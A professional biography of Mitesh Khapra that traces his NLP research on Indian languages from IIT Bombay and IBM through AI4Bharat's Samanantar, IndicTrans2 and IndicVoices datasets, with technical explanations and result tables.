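# Mitesh Khapra: a professional biography

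## IIT Bombay and IBM Research India, to 2016

Mitesh M. Khapra is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras who works on AI for Indian languages. He is known mainly for AI4Bharat, the research lab he co-founded in 2019, which builds open datasets and models for those languages.

Khapra works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language in tasks such as translation, search, transcription and question answering. In India, this work has to cover many languages. The Eighth Schedule of the constitution lists 22, known as the scheduled languages, which range from Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, to much smaller ones such as Bodo.

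Most NLP systems learn from examples. A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations, and a program that sorts news by topic learns from articles that people have already labelled. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, meaning that it has little digital text, recorded speech or annotated data for training a system. *Projecting Parameters for Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation* (Khapra, Shah and colleagues, 2009) put Bengali's speakers at 185 million, but the study had only 9,435 annotated words of Bengali, compared with 50,890 of Hindi. *An Autoencoder Approach to Learning Bilingual Word Representations* (Chandar, Lauly and colleagues, 2014), which Khapra co-wrote, still counted Hindi among the languages with scarce annotated data, along with Marathi, Bodo, Farsi and Urdu. Annotation is slow and expensive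 because people have to do it by hand, and in most of his early research Khapra looked for ways to need less of it.

### From software jobs to a doctorate

Khapra began his career as a software engineer at Infosys and also worked as a senior software engineer at LG Soft India, according to The Org's *Mitesh Khapra*. This directory profile gives no dates for either job. He completed an M.Tech at IIT Bombay in July 2008 and a PhD there in January 2012. IIT Madras' *Mitesh M. Khapra* gives his thesis subject as "reusing resources for multilingual computation".

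That biography does not name a supervisor, but it was probably Pushpak Bhattacharyya, who co-wrote nine of the eleven papers from 2009 to 2011 on Khapra's IIT Madras publication list. Bhattacharyya (1962–2025) was a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay and a former director of IIT Patna, according to the Indian National Academy of Engineering's *Obituary Prof. Pushpak Bhattacharyya* (2025). He was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, in 2016. ACL's *In Memory of Professor Pushpak Bhattacharyya* (2025) credits his research with laying foundations for the field in India, particularly in machine translation and the study of meaning for languages with scarce resources.

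Khapra received the IBM PhD Fellowship and the Microsoft Rising Star Award while he was still a student. His biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, dates both to 2011.

Multilingual models, each a single neural network trained on text in many languages, have since replaced the methods he developed in these years, so the scores below are of historical interest.

### Borrowing word senses from Hindi

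In the late 2000s, consortia of ten or eleven Indian institutes were building translation and search systems for six or seven languages. The translation systems had to determine which meaning a word has in a given sentence, a task called word sense disambiguation. The English word "sea" can mean a body of salt water, anything apparently limitless, or turbulent water.

A program could learn to choose between such meanings from a wordnet and a body of text in which someone had marked the intended sense of each ambiguous word. A wordnet is a dictionary that groups synonyms into sets, one per concept, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Producing both resources for every Indian language would have cost a great deal, so Khapra and colleagues proposed to produce them for Hindi and carry the statistics over to Marathi, Bengali and Tamil.

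The transfer used a multilingual dictionary that Khapra had helped to design. Each row represents one concept. The row for "a youthful male person" contains *ladkaa*, *baalak* and *bachchaa* in Hindi, and *mulgaa*, *porgaa* and *por* in Marathi. Every row is built around a Hindi synonym set, so the Hindi wordnet's relations carry over to the other languages without extra work. Lexicographers then linked individual words by hand, matching *mulgaa*, for example, with *ladkaa* as its best Hindi equivalent.

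These links made it possible to estimate how often a Marathi word takes each of its senses without any sense-marked Marathi text. With such text, the probability of sense S for word W is a simple ratio:

P(S | W) = count(S, W) ÷ total count of W in all its senses

Take the Marathi word *saagar*, which can mean "sea" or "abundance". Hindi has the word *saagar* too, but the lexicographers had linked the Marathi word to Hindi *samudra* in the sense of "sea" and to Hindi *saagar* in the sense of "abundance". So the method substitutes Hindi counts, sense by sense:

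P(sea | *saagar*) ≈ count(sea, *samudra*) ÷ [count(sea, *samudra*) + count(abundance, *saagar*)]

In Hindi tourism text, this gave 1.00 for "sea" and 0 for "abundance", the same values as sense-marked Marathi tourism text. For *thikan*, the estimate was 0.878 for "place" and 0.12 for "home", compared with 0.962 and 0.037 in the Marathi text. Across all the words compared, the agreement was weaker. The authors reported a rank correlation of 0.299, where 1 means identical order, and generously interpreted it as a sign of high similarity.

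The probabilities then went into a scoring rule, modelled on the energy function of a Hopfield network, an early kind of neural network. For each ambiguous word the program picks the sense i with the highest value of

θᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ WᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the probability just described. The factor θᵢ is 1 if the sense is one of the dominant concepts of the subject area (such as "body of water" in tourism), 0.5 if it falls under such a concept, and 0.001 otherwise. The sum runs over the words in the sentence whose senses the program has already chosen, and Wᵢⱼ is larger when two senses often occur near each other and are close together in the wordnet. The program starts with words that have only one sense, then moves on to increasingly ambiguous ones. In "The river flows through this region to meet the sea", it chooses a sense for "river" first. Because rivers and bodies of water often appear together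 in tourism text, "river" then raises the score of the body-of-water sense of "sea".

The authors tested the method on hand-marked text in three languages. The scores below are F-scores, which combine the share of the program's answers that were right with the share of all ambiguous words it got right. The baseline always picks the first sense in the wordnet.

| Test text | Trained on the language itself | Trained on Hindi and carried over | First-sense baseline |
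|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, tourism | 80.85 | 71.86 | 58.07 |
| Bengali, tourism | 79.94 | 79.79 | 52.25 |
| Tamil, tourism | 88.83 | 78.82 | 65.62 |
| Marathi, health | 82.74 | 71.62 | 60.32 |

Borrowing from Hindi lowered scores by 9 to 11 points in three of the four tests but still beat the baseline by at least 11. Bengali scores barely fell, perhaps because Bengali had so little annotated text of its own that five times as much Hindi made up the difference. The paper concluded that a project could accept lower accuracy to save the cost of annotation.

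The saving depended on a linked dictionary, which someone still had to build and which held 29,833 concepts for Hindi but only 5,727 for Tamil. It also depended on having marked Hindi text from the same subject area as the text in the other language. In 2011 Khapra, Salil Joshi and Bhattacharyya published *It Takes Two to Tango*, which described an unsupervised method for estimating sense distributions from a pair of languages without marked text in either.

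### Matching names through a bridge language

During his doctorate, Khapra also interned at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore, where he worked on how software handles names. Names are difficult for translation systems because most of them are in no dictionary, and search engines have to process them constantly. The usual remedy is transliteration, which writes a name in another script according to its sound. A program can also mine transliterations by searching large collections of text in two languages for names that match, but it normally needs thousands of known name pairs in those languages to learn to recognize a match.

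Many language pairs have no such list. For example, English–Greek and English–Tamil name pairs are easy to find on the web, but Greek–Tamil pairs are not. In *PR + RQ ≈ PQ* (2010), Khapra, Udupa and colleagues showed how to learn to match names between languages P and Q from the name pairs that each shares with a bridge language, R.

Their program first breaks each name into pairs of adjacent letters. "Marie" becomes *ma, ar, ri, ie* and "Mary" becomes *ma, ar, ry*. Treat each letter pair as one coordinate of a vector, with a 1 if the name contains it and a 0 if it does not, and the two names differ in three places (*ri*, *ie* and *ry*), so the squared distance between them is 3. The program converts distance into similarity with the formula

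similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ 2ε²)

where ε sets how fast similarity falls off. With ε at 1, purely for illustration, "Marie" and "Mary" score about 0.22, and identical names score 1.

This fails across scripts, since "Mary" in Latin letters and the same name in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, have no letter pairs in common. The authors therefore used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique that takes two sets of paired vectors, X and Y, and finds a direction in each along which the pairs rise and fall together as closely as possible. Formally, it looks for the directions a and b that maximise

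aᵀXYᵀb ÷ (√(aᵀXXᵀa) · √(bᵀYYᵀb))

Several such directions together make up a common space in which a name and its transliteration land near each other.

To build that space for English and Hindi without any English–Hindi pairs, the researchers used Kannada, a language of southern India, as a bridge. They collected 5,000 English–Kannada and 5,000 Kannada–Hindi name pairs. The Kannada name in each pair supplies the first vector. The second vector has a section each for English and Hindi, and the section for the missing language is filled with zeros. Running the analysis on all 10,000 pairs yields one projection for each of the three languages. To find "Mary" in Hindi text, the program applies the English projection to "Mary" and the Hindi projection to every candidate, then ranks the candidates by distance.

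Khapra and his coauthors used mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each test name of 1 if the program ranks the correct match first, ½ if second, and ⅓ if third. They compared their program with MINT, an earlier system that Udupa had worked on, which learned from about 16,000 direct name pairs. When each article came with its counterpart in the other language, the bridge method scored 0.80 to MINT's 0.82 on English–Tamil, 0.82 to 0.93 on English–Hindi, and 0.77 to 0.79 on English–Russian. When the program had to find the counterpart first, the gap on English–Tamil widened to 0.68 against 0.84. In the hardest setting, a large English–Tamil collection where an article might have no counterpart, the bridge method scored higher than MINT, 0.62 to 0.58, though on only 228 names.

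English was one of the two languages in every test, so the experiments simulated scarcity by leaving out direct pairs that existed. This made the comparison with MINT possible but left a pair like Greek and Tamil untested. A companion paper by Khapra, Kumaran and Bhattacharyya (2010), *Everybody loves a rich cousin*, studied bridge languages for producing transliterations rather than finding them in existing text.

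### IBM Research India

After his doctorate, Khapra spent four and a half years as a researcher at IBM Research India. He first worked on statistical machine translation, and two papers from 2013 deal with reordering, which means putting translated words into the order the target language requires. He later worked on argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims and evidence from text. *Show Me Your Evidence* (2015), which he wrote with Ruty Rinott, Noam Slonim and others, presented a method for detecting evidence relevant to a given context.

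The work closest to his thesis was the autoencoder paper of 2014. It addressed the same shortage as the Hindi project, but replaced the hand-built dictionary with a neural network that learns from translated sentences. Such a network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers (40 in this case), so that words of similar meaning have similar vectors. Chandar and colleagues wanted this to hold across two languages, for example for "dog" and French "chien". Their method needed only the paired sentences, whereas most earlier methods needed word alignments, a record of which word in a sentence corresponds to which word in its translation.

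An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. Here the input is a sentence without its word order. The network adds up the vectors of the words present, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and predicts from the result which words the sentence contained. The bilingual version must also predict the words of the translation. Given "the dog barked", it must predict the words of "le chien a jappé", and it can do so reliably only if words and their translations end up with related vectors.

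For a sentence x and its translation y, training minimises

ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(y, x) + ℓ(x) + ℓ(y) + β ℓ([x, y], [x, y]) − λ cor(a(x), a(y))

Each ℓ is an error. The first two measure how badly the network predicts y from x and x from y, the next two measure how badly it rebuilds each sentence from itself, and the β term measures how badly it rebuilds both when given both. In the last term, a(x) and a(y) are the summed word vectors before the non-linear step, and cor is the correlation between them, added up over the 40 dimensions. Because of the minus sign, training favors higher correlation, which was also the aim of canonical correlation analysis in the work on names.

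The authors tried two versions of the decoder, the part of the network that makes the predictions. One estimates the presence or absence of every word in the vocabulary at once. The other reaches each word through a series of left-or-right choices down a tree, which takes far fewer steps. The β and λ terms brought no particular benefit with the tree decoder, so they set both to zero for it.

They trained the networks on proceedings of the European Parliament, about 2 million sentence pairs, and tested them on Reuters news. They trained a classifier to sort articles into four categories using 1,000 labelled examples in one language, then used it to sort articles in the other. The table gives the percentage it sorted correctly. "Aligned vectors" come from an earlier method by Klementiev and colleagues that used word alignments, and "translation" means translating the test articles by machine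 before classifying them.

| Trained on → tested on | Full-vocabulary decoder | Tree decoder | Aligned vectors | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 91.8 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 |
| German → English | 74.2 | 60.1 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| English → French | 84.6 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| French → English | 74.2 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 |
| English → Spanish | 49.0 | 59.4 | 31.3 | 52.0 |
| Spanish → English | 64.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |

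The full-vocabulary decoder did best in five of the six rows. The exception was English to Spanish, where it fell below plain machine translation and the other decoder did best. With only 500,000 sentence pairs, plus unlabelled news text, the full-vocabulary decoder reached 87.9 percent from English to German. In the reviews published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one referee called the results promising but found "too many imprecisions in the experimental setup".

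The paper's introduction names Hindi, Marathi and Bodo among the languages that need such a method, but all three language pairs it was tested on were European. The method could do without labelled documents in the second language only because it had a very large parallel corpus, which low-resource languages generally lack too.

Sarath Chandar, one of the two lead authors, and Balaraman Ravindran, who now heads IIT Madras's Wadhwani School, were already at IIT Madras when the paper appeared; Khapra, Vikas Raykar and Amrita Saha were at IBM. Khapra, Chandar and Ravindran continued to collaborate, and in 2016 they published *Bridge Correlational Neural Networks* with Janarthanan Rajendran, which used the bridge idea from the 2010 paper in neural networks. Khapra left IBM for IIT Madras the same year.

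## Teaching at IIT Madras and founding AI4Bharat, 2016 to 2021

Khapra joined IIT Madras in 2016 as an assistant professor of computer science, according to the newspaper Patrika (2025). He still held that rank in January 2020, when Babu (2020) reported on one of his ventures in *IITM-incubated One-Fourth Labs launches affordable data science course*. By July 2022 he was an associate professor, according to AI4Bharat's *AI4Bhārat Launch at IIT Madras 28th July 2022*.

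He received three honours in his first six years there. The first was a Google Faculty Research Award, which IIT Madras' *Google Faculty Award* lists under 2018. His course biography dates it to 2017, perhaps because Google named the round for one year and announced the winners in the next. In 2019 he received the institute's Young Faculty Recognition Award for teaching, research and professional service. The text of the department's notice (IIT Madras, 2019) gives the year as 2016, but this is almost certainly a slip, since the notice is dated September 6, 2019 and has 2019 in its heading. At ACL's 2022 conference, Khapra and Akash Kumar Mohankumar won an Outstanding Paper Award for *Active Evaluation*, a paper on comparing text-generating systems with fewer human judgments.

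### Deep-learning courses

In July 2018 Khapra began teaching a free public course on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) through NPTEL, an online programme run by the IITs and other Indian institutes. The syllabus starts with the earliest mathematical models of a neuron and ends with attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input. According to NPTEL's *Deep Learning*, 12,802 learners enrolled in that first run, 900 registered for the exam and 701 qualified for a certificate.

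Enrolment fell to 5,999 in 2019, and 375 students qualified. Sudarshan Iyengar of IIT Ropar took over later runs, using Khapra's videos, and the course was still running in 2026. Khapra and Iyengar's *Deep Learning* lists 16,646 enrolments and 4,770 exam registrations for the run that began in January 2026. Exam registrations were 29 percent of enrolments, up from 7 percent in 2018.

Khapra also taught outside the institute. He and Pratyush Kumar, another assistant professor in his department, founded One Fourth Labs, a start-up at the IIT Madras Research Park. In January 2019 they opened its online school, PadhAI, whose name means "studies" or "study AI" in Hindi and sounds like the word for "path" in Tamil. DT Next's *IIT-M launches online start-up course in AI* (2019) described the venture as a benefit for underprivileged students. PadhAI's first course, on deep learning, cost Rs 1,000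 for students and faculty and Rs 5,000 for working professionals, according to The Pioneer's *IIT Madras launches start up to train students in AI*. Babu reported that a data-science course followed in January 2020, also at Rs 1,000 for students, when most competing courses cost tens of thousands of rupees or more.

The courses carried no IIT Madras credit, and the start-up issued the certificates. The best students might be invited to a summer residency at the Research Park. PadhAI put its "learning network" at more than 10,000 people, which is not a count of those who took or finished a course.

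### Two papers on question answering

Indian languages took up only a small part of Khapra's research in these years. Most of his papers were on question answering, conversation systems and text generation. Two from 2018 examined how researchers in those areas measured progress.

A reading-comprehension system answers questions about a given passage. By 2018 the best systems came close to human scores on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles. But many of those questions reused the wording of the passage, so a program could do well by matching keywords. *DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that Khapra built with three researchers at IBM, made keyword matching harder by using two accounts of the same story.

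They collected two plot summaries for each of 7,680 films, a shorter one from Wikipedia and a longer one from the film database IMDb. Crowd workers wrote questions and answers from the shorter version, and a second group answered the same questions from the longer one. One question about *Twelve Monkeys* is "Who gives Cole a handgun?" In the Wikipedia plot, Jose gives Cole "a handgun", but in the IMDb plot he gives him "a revolver", so a system answering from the longer plot has to know that a revolver is a handgun. The second group marked 13 percent of its questions as unanswerable. The dataset contained 186,089 question-answer pairs.

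The tests used BiDAF, which answers by marking a stretch of the passage and scored within a few points of the best systems on SQuAD. Its F-score, a measure of overlap between its answers and the human ones, was 50.6 when it read the plot the question came from and 16.3 when it read the other one. Selecting relevant sentences first raised the lower score to 21.5.

Part of that gap arose because BiDAF can only copy from the passage, and about half the answers from the longer plots do not appear there word for word. But even on questions whose answers do appear, it scored 26.3 on the longer plots and 57.5 on the shorter ones. Length explained little of the difference, since cutting each long plot to the size of a short one, around the known answer, added only 4.3 points to the score achieved with the sentence-picking step.

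The other paper dealt with programs that write questions, which researchers use to produce training data. Researchers usually scored these programs with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. Nema and Khapra (2018) pointed out in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* that a question can score high and still be unanswerable. If the reference is "Who was the director of Titanic?", then "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9 and "director of Titanic?" scores 36.8, although only the second makes sense.

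They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and damaged them by dropping names, content words or function words (such as "the" and "of"), or by changing the question word. Two people then rated how answerable each damaged question was. The authors' remedy was to mix BLEU with a second score:

Q-BLEU = δ × answerability + (1 − δ) × BLEU

Answerability measures how well the question matches the reference on four kinds of words: names, other content words, question words and function words. The weight for each kind and the value of δ were fitted to a sample of the human ratings and checked on the remaining questions. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

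| Questions about | BLEU | Q-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 0.065 | 0.233 |
| A film database | −0.020 | 0.826 |
| Images | −0.086 | 0.373 |

The case against plain BLEU is strong, but the replacement worked well only on the film database, where a missing name usually ruins the question. On Wikipedia passages, it gave 0.84 to "When did begin working for the Continental Edison Company?", which people rated at 0.10. All the test questions had been artificially damaged in the same ways as the questions used to set the weights. The researchers had tried 200 questions from a real question-writing program and found them too poor for a systematic study.

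*Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) called this the only significant earlier attempt its authors could find to measure answerability. They objected that scores based on word overlap still fail on some questions, and proposed a method that needs no reference question.

### The start of AI4Bharat

Khapra and Kumar launched AI4Bharat on July 10, 2019. Bharat is the Hindi name for India. The founders described a community that would apply AI to agriculture, health care, smart cities, digital services and sustainability, according to Careers360's *IIT Madras Faculty launch Platform to accelerate AI Innovation in India* (2019). These first plans were much broader than Patrika's account of the lab as Khapra's response to the shortage of data in Indian languages. Kumar complained that Western problems drove AI research, so that self-driving cars took priority over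 systems to monitor rural roads. OpenGov Asia mentioned translation between Indian languages as a suggested project, alongside a system to give farmers real-time information about their crops.

Khapra's immediate goal was to recruit 100 AI experts and 50 specialists from other fields. Students could join too. The founders would mentor them, and One Fourth Labs would supply courses. Khapra also wanted to work closely with the government, which he called "the only way to achieve impact at scale".

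The lab later narrowed its work to language. Accel's *Building AI4Bharat*, which introduces an interview with Khapra, describes a move from early experiments in "mapping real-world problems" to basic language technology that others could build on. Anoop Kunchukuttan, a Microsoft researcher who had also studied under Bhattacharyya at IIT Bombay, was part of the lab early on and describes himself as a founding member and co-lead. In 2020 he, Khapra, Kumar and others published IndicCorp, a large collection of text in Indian languages that became the main source of text for the lab's first big translation project.

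That project, Samanantar, had 18 authors. Eight were from the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit, and seven of those eight were also from the software company Tarento Technologies. EkStep paid for staff and cloud computing, the Robert Bosch Centre at IIT Madras funded fellowships for the two lead authors, and Google contributed computing time. Larger support from Nilekani Philanthropies and the government's Bhashini programme came later, as did Kumar's next company, Sarvam AI.

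### Samanantar

In *Samanantar*, Ramesh, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2021) set out to build a parallel corpus between English and 11 Indian languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Commissioning translations on that scale would have been slow and expensive, so they searched the web for sentences that were already translations of each other.

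One pair from their error analysis shows how the search worked and how it could go wrong. A Telugu sentence, presumably from a news site, reports that the badminton player Parupalli Kashyap has reached the quarterfinals of the Korea Open. For news sites, the program pulls the text out of each article, splits it into sentences and sets each Telugu sentence beside all the English sentences published in the same month, because the sites tend to cover the same events. LaBSE, a neural network trained on 109 languages, turns every sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The program then compares the Telugu vector t with each English vector s:

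similarity = (s · t) ÷ (|s| × |t|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The best match for the Kashyap sentence scored 0.88, well above the cut-off of 0.75 for news sites. The program then discards duplicates, pairs whose English side has fewer than four words, and pairs in which either sentence is in the wrong language. The Kashyap pair passed all these checks, but its English sentence says he reached the semifinals.

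The team used the same comparison on subtitles from educational videos and on scanned government documents, which software had first converted to text. IndicCorp was harder because it had no dates or matching documents to narrow the search, and its English part held 100.6 million sentences. The program compressed the English vectors and sorted them into 100,000 clusters, then searched only the 1,024 nearest clusters for each Indian-language sentence. Compression distorted the similarity scores but largely preserved their order, so the program took the top match, recalculated its score from the full vectors and kept the pair if the score exceeded 0.80.

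This mining produced 37.4 million pairs, and existing collections added 12.4 million, for a total of 49.7 million. Hindi had the most, with 10.1 million, and Assamese the fewest, with 141,000.

English then served as a bridge between the Indian languages. If the same English sentence had both a Hindi and a Tamil match, those two sentences became a Hindi–Tamil pair. This yielded 83.4 million pairs across the 55 possible language combinations, but it could also pass on errors. A Hindi sentence that correctly matched the English one about Kashyap's semifinal would be paired with a Telugu sentence about a quarterfinal.

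To check the mined data, 38 native speakers rated 9,566 pairs from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. Pairs well above the cut-off averaged 4.63, those just above it 3.89, and rejected pairs just below it 2.94. Of the accepted pairs in the sample, 79.5 percent were accurate (scoring at least 4). Common errors included wrong numbers, such as "ten districts" instead of six.

The filter worked less well for the languages that most needed data. Accepted Assamese pairs averaged only 3.52. In Odia, rejected pairs scored 4.33 and those just above the cut-off 4.34, so the cut-off discarded good translations. LaBSE also gave longer sentences lower scores, although the human raters did not. The authors added the 12.4 million older pairs without any new cleaning, even though they had found some of those collections "extremely noisy".

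Khapra and his coauthors trained a translation model, IndicTrans, on the corpus. They first converted all the Indian scripts to Devanagari, so that related words would look alike and the model could use what it learned from languages with more data to translate those with little. To measure what the new pairs added, they trained a second version on the existing data alone and tested both on FLORES, an independent benchmark. The table gives BLEU scores for five of the languages, along with the better of Google's and Microsoft's scores.

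| Language and direction | Existing data | Samanantar | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi → English | 34.3 | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Tamil → English | 24.2 | 28.6 | 31.9 |
| Kannada → English | 19.5 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| Punjabi → English | 30.3 | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| Assamese → English | 17.1 | 23.3 | 24.9 |
| English → Hindi | 32.2 | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| English → Tamil | 10.2 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| English → Kannada | 9.9 | 18.9 | 32.6 |
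| English → Punjabi | 21.3 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| English → Assamese | 7.0 | 6.9 | 13.6 |

Across all 11 languages, the new data raised scores by an average of 4.7 points for translation into English and 4.0 points for translation from English. Assamese, for which mining had found only 34,000 new pairs, gained nothing in translation from English. IndicTrans beat both companies' systems on two sets of tests from the Workshop on Asian Translation, but those tests consist largely of news, like much of the training data. On FLORES, the authors described their models as "a few points behind" the commercial ones. That is accurate for translation into English, but from English into Tamil and Kannada the gap was 12 to 14 points.

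The lab later produced a larger corpus, BPCC, with 230 million pairs covering 22 languages. *Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation in Low-resource Indic Languages*, a 2025 review, still described Samanantar as particularly valuable for translation between Indian languages.

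## Collecting language data across India, 2022 to 2025

AI4Bharat became a funded centre on July 28, 2022. Rohini Nilekani and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys who helped create India's digital identity system, gave it 36 crore rupees (360 million rupees, or about $4.5 million at the time) through Nilekani Philanthropies. IIT Madras (2022) announced the sum in a press release for the opening of the Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat. A second grant in June 2025 brought the total to 70 crore rupees (about $8 million), according to Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat*.

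Khapra told TIME that Indian-language technology trails English "because we do not have enough data for Indian languages", a remark quoted in Entrepreneur India's *Five Things to Know About Mitesh Khapra’s Work* (2025). During his doctorate he had looked for ways to work with less hand-made data, but now he had the money to commission it.

Much of that money came from Bhashini, the Indian government's programme to offer digital services in Indian languages. Its grant made IIT Madras the programme's Data Management Unit and paid the lab's translators, transcribers and reviewers, as Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024) explain in *IndicVoices*. The Nilekani grants paid for students, developers, computing and managers for the fieldwork. Bhashini adopted the lab's models for its services, according to Business Standard's *Nandan Nilekani commits second multi-year grant to AI4Bharat at IIT Madras*.

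### Translation for 22 languages

Samanantar had covered half of the 22 scheduled languages. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) presented the first translation system, commercial or open, to support all 22. Khapra was the paper's corresponding author.

The team again mined sentence pairs from the web for 12 languages with plenty of text online. This supplied nearly all of the 126 million new pairs in its training corpus, BPCC. The team also filtered the older collections more strictly and threw out about three-quarters of the pairs because their sentences did not match well enough. Samanantar shrank to 19.4 million pairs, about two-fifths of its original size.

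Languages such as Dogri and Santali had too little text online to mine, so the team relied on professional translators for them. The translators translated English Wikipedia sentences into the scheduled languages and produced 644,000 sentence pairs in all, including 18,700 for Dogri.

The lab also created a benchmark, IN22, of 2,527 English sentences with translations into all 22 languages. The sentences came from Wikipedia, Indian government websites, digital libraries and invented everyday conversations. Translators had to work from scratch, and the team checked for copying by comparing their work with the output of several translation programs. If it resembled one program's output much more closely than the others', a new translator redid it.

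Gala and colleagues scored the systems mainly with chrF++, which counts matching sequences of letters as well as whole words, so it gives partial credit for a correct word with the wrong ending. On the general part of IN22, IndicTrans2 beat Google by an average of 4.2 points and Microsoft by 1.7 in translation from English into the languages each company supported. It led Google by 10 points in Dogri. On the independent FLORES benchmark, its average leads fell to 0.3 and 0.2, and Google was half a point ahead in translation into English. IndicTrans2 had roughly caught up with the commercial systems in the larger languages and made its clearest advance in the small ones.

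Those scores are now out of date. The lab later released BhasaAnuvaad, a speech translation dataset with 44,400 hours of audio in 13 languages, according to the government portal IndiaAI. It also released newer translation models in 2026.

### Choosing districts and speakers

Speech was harder to collect than text. The lab's largest earlier speech dataset, Shrutilipi, had 6,457 hours of speech, but all of it was read aloud and it covered only 12 languages. Such recordings give the systems trained on them few examples of how people talk when they order groceries or argue over a price. So for IndicVoices, the lab set out to record spontaneous speech in all 22 scheduled languages.

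Javed and colleagues planned to visit 408 of India's 742 districts. For each language, they considered the districts where most people speak it and aimed to cover 60 to 80 percent of them to capture regional accents and vocabulary. They had to skip about 40 percent of the districts for widespread languages such as Hindi and Urdu because of their budget. Choosing districts this way also left out people who live where another language dominates, such as Tamil speakers in Mumbai.

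In each district they wanted 100 to 150 speakers, with equal numbers of men and women. At least 15 percent had to come from each of four age groups (18–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60) and from each of four levels of education, from no schooling to a postgraduate degree. At least 10 percent each had to be blue-collar workers, white-collar workers and unemployed people. These minimums ensured that the data included every group, but not that the groups' shares of the sample matched their shares of the population.

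The researchers considered recording four or five times as many people for four or five minutes each. They decided against it because warm-up questions would have taken up most of that time, and they would still have had to pay each person for half a day.

Commercial agencies could find speakers of Hindi, Tamil and other languages spoken in large cities, but they had little presence in the remote areas where people speak Dogri, Manipuri or Santali. For 12 languages, the lab therefore worked with universities, local foundations and independent social workers. In each district, one or two well-connected local people told others about the project. Five to seven coordinators, usually young graduates, then sat with the participants while they recorded. About half the coordinators were women, so that female participants would feel comfortable.

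*IndicVoices* (2025), AI4Bharat's own account of the fieldwork, describes frequent setbacks. In Madurai, where the first pilot took place, people hesitated to give personal details because they feared fraud, especially when the tasks mentioned digital payments. Snow made recording in Kashmir almost impossible from December to February. Curfews, riots and internet shutdowns delayed work in Manipur. People over 60 were hard to find, so the teams had to visit old-age homes and senior citizens' clubs. In Jammu, however, older Dogri speakers were eager to take part and preserve their language.

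### What people said

Each participant recorded on their own phone, using an app that works offline. They read out four Wikipedia sentences and ten keywords, then spoke 16 commands that people might give to a voice assistant, a payment app, an online grocer or a government service. They acted out two customer-service calls and gave one good and one bad product review. They also listed names, places, dates and numbers, which speech-recognition systems often get wrong. Participants who couldn't read their language skipped the reading tasks.

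The rest was unscripted. After three easy questions, such as what their typical day was like, participants answered four more on subjects they had chosen. Finally, they did three role-plays by telephone with another participant. In one, a dealer and a customer discuss the rice varieties native to Palakkad, a district in Kerala. The team used ordinary telephone lines, which carry less detail than an app recording, because many poorer Indians have no smartphone and would reach a voice service by calling it.

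The researchers needed several attempts to find questions that made people talk. "Talk about politics" was too vague, so they worked with journalists and linguists to write about 2,500 specific questions. When they asked people in Madurai about a local tourist attraction, nearly everyone described the same temple, so they added 8 to 15 hints to each question to draw out other answers. A scenario about hailing a cab meant little to many villagers, so the team changed it to arranging transport for cattle or grain.

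In the first release, 74 percent of the audio was people speaking freely on their own, 17 percent was conversation and 9 percent was reading. The researchers had wanted at least 25 percent conversation but found it hard to get two strangers to say much to each other.

### Checks, transcripts and pay

The lab needed at least 20 minutes of usable speech from each person. A coordinator checked every recording on the spot. Three to five experts per language then listened to all the recordings again and tagged 23 kinds of error. They found that some coordinators, eager to help, had written out whole answers for people to read aloud.

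They also found that some entries gave the wrong age or gender to fill a quota, that several people sometimes spoke under one participant's number, and that some people took part more than once under different numbers. To verify identities, the lab began asking participants for a short video. Female staff compared it with the recordings and the registration form, then deleted the video. Women who did not want to appear on video could make a live call to a female staff member instead.

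Transcription was also difficult because Indian languages had no clear rules for writing down everyday speech. Hindi speakers often pronounce *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, which is not in the dictionary. The lab decided to produce two versions of each transcript. The first records what the transcriber hears, with tags for 89 other sounds such as horns and crying babies, and the second uses standard spelling. Many transcribers at first disliked typing what looked to them like mistakes.

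Software split the longer recordings at pauses into pieces averaging nine seconds. One person transcribed each piece, a second reviewed the transcript, and a senior expert checked it again and produced the standard version. About 700 people worked on the transcripts.

IIT Madras's ethics committee approved the project. Coordinators explained the purpose, the time required, the pay and the possible uses of the data, and participants signed a consent form. They could skip any task. Sessions lasted one to four hours, and the lab paid half a day's wage at the local rate. The lab keeps personal details private but publishes the recordings under a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone may use them commercially if they credit the source. Speakers receive no further payment, even if a company profits from the recordings.

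The dataset has grown more than threefold since its first release in March 2024. The middle row below comes from IndiaAI, and the last row comes from AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices*, the dataset's download page. AIKosh's *IndicVoices*, the listing in the government's data repository, has the same totals for hours, speakers and districts as the last row.

| Release | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed | Speakers | Districts |
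|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7,348 | 1,639 | 16,237 | 145 |
| Intermediate | 12,000 | 3,200 | 22,563 | 208 |
| December 2025 | 23,700 | 11,200 | 51,000 | more than 400 |

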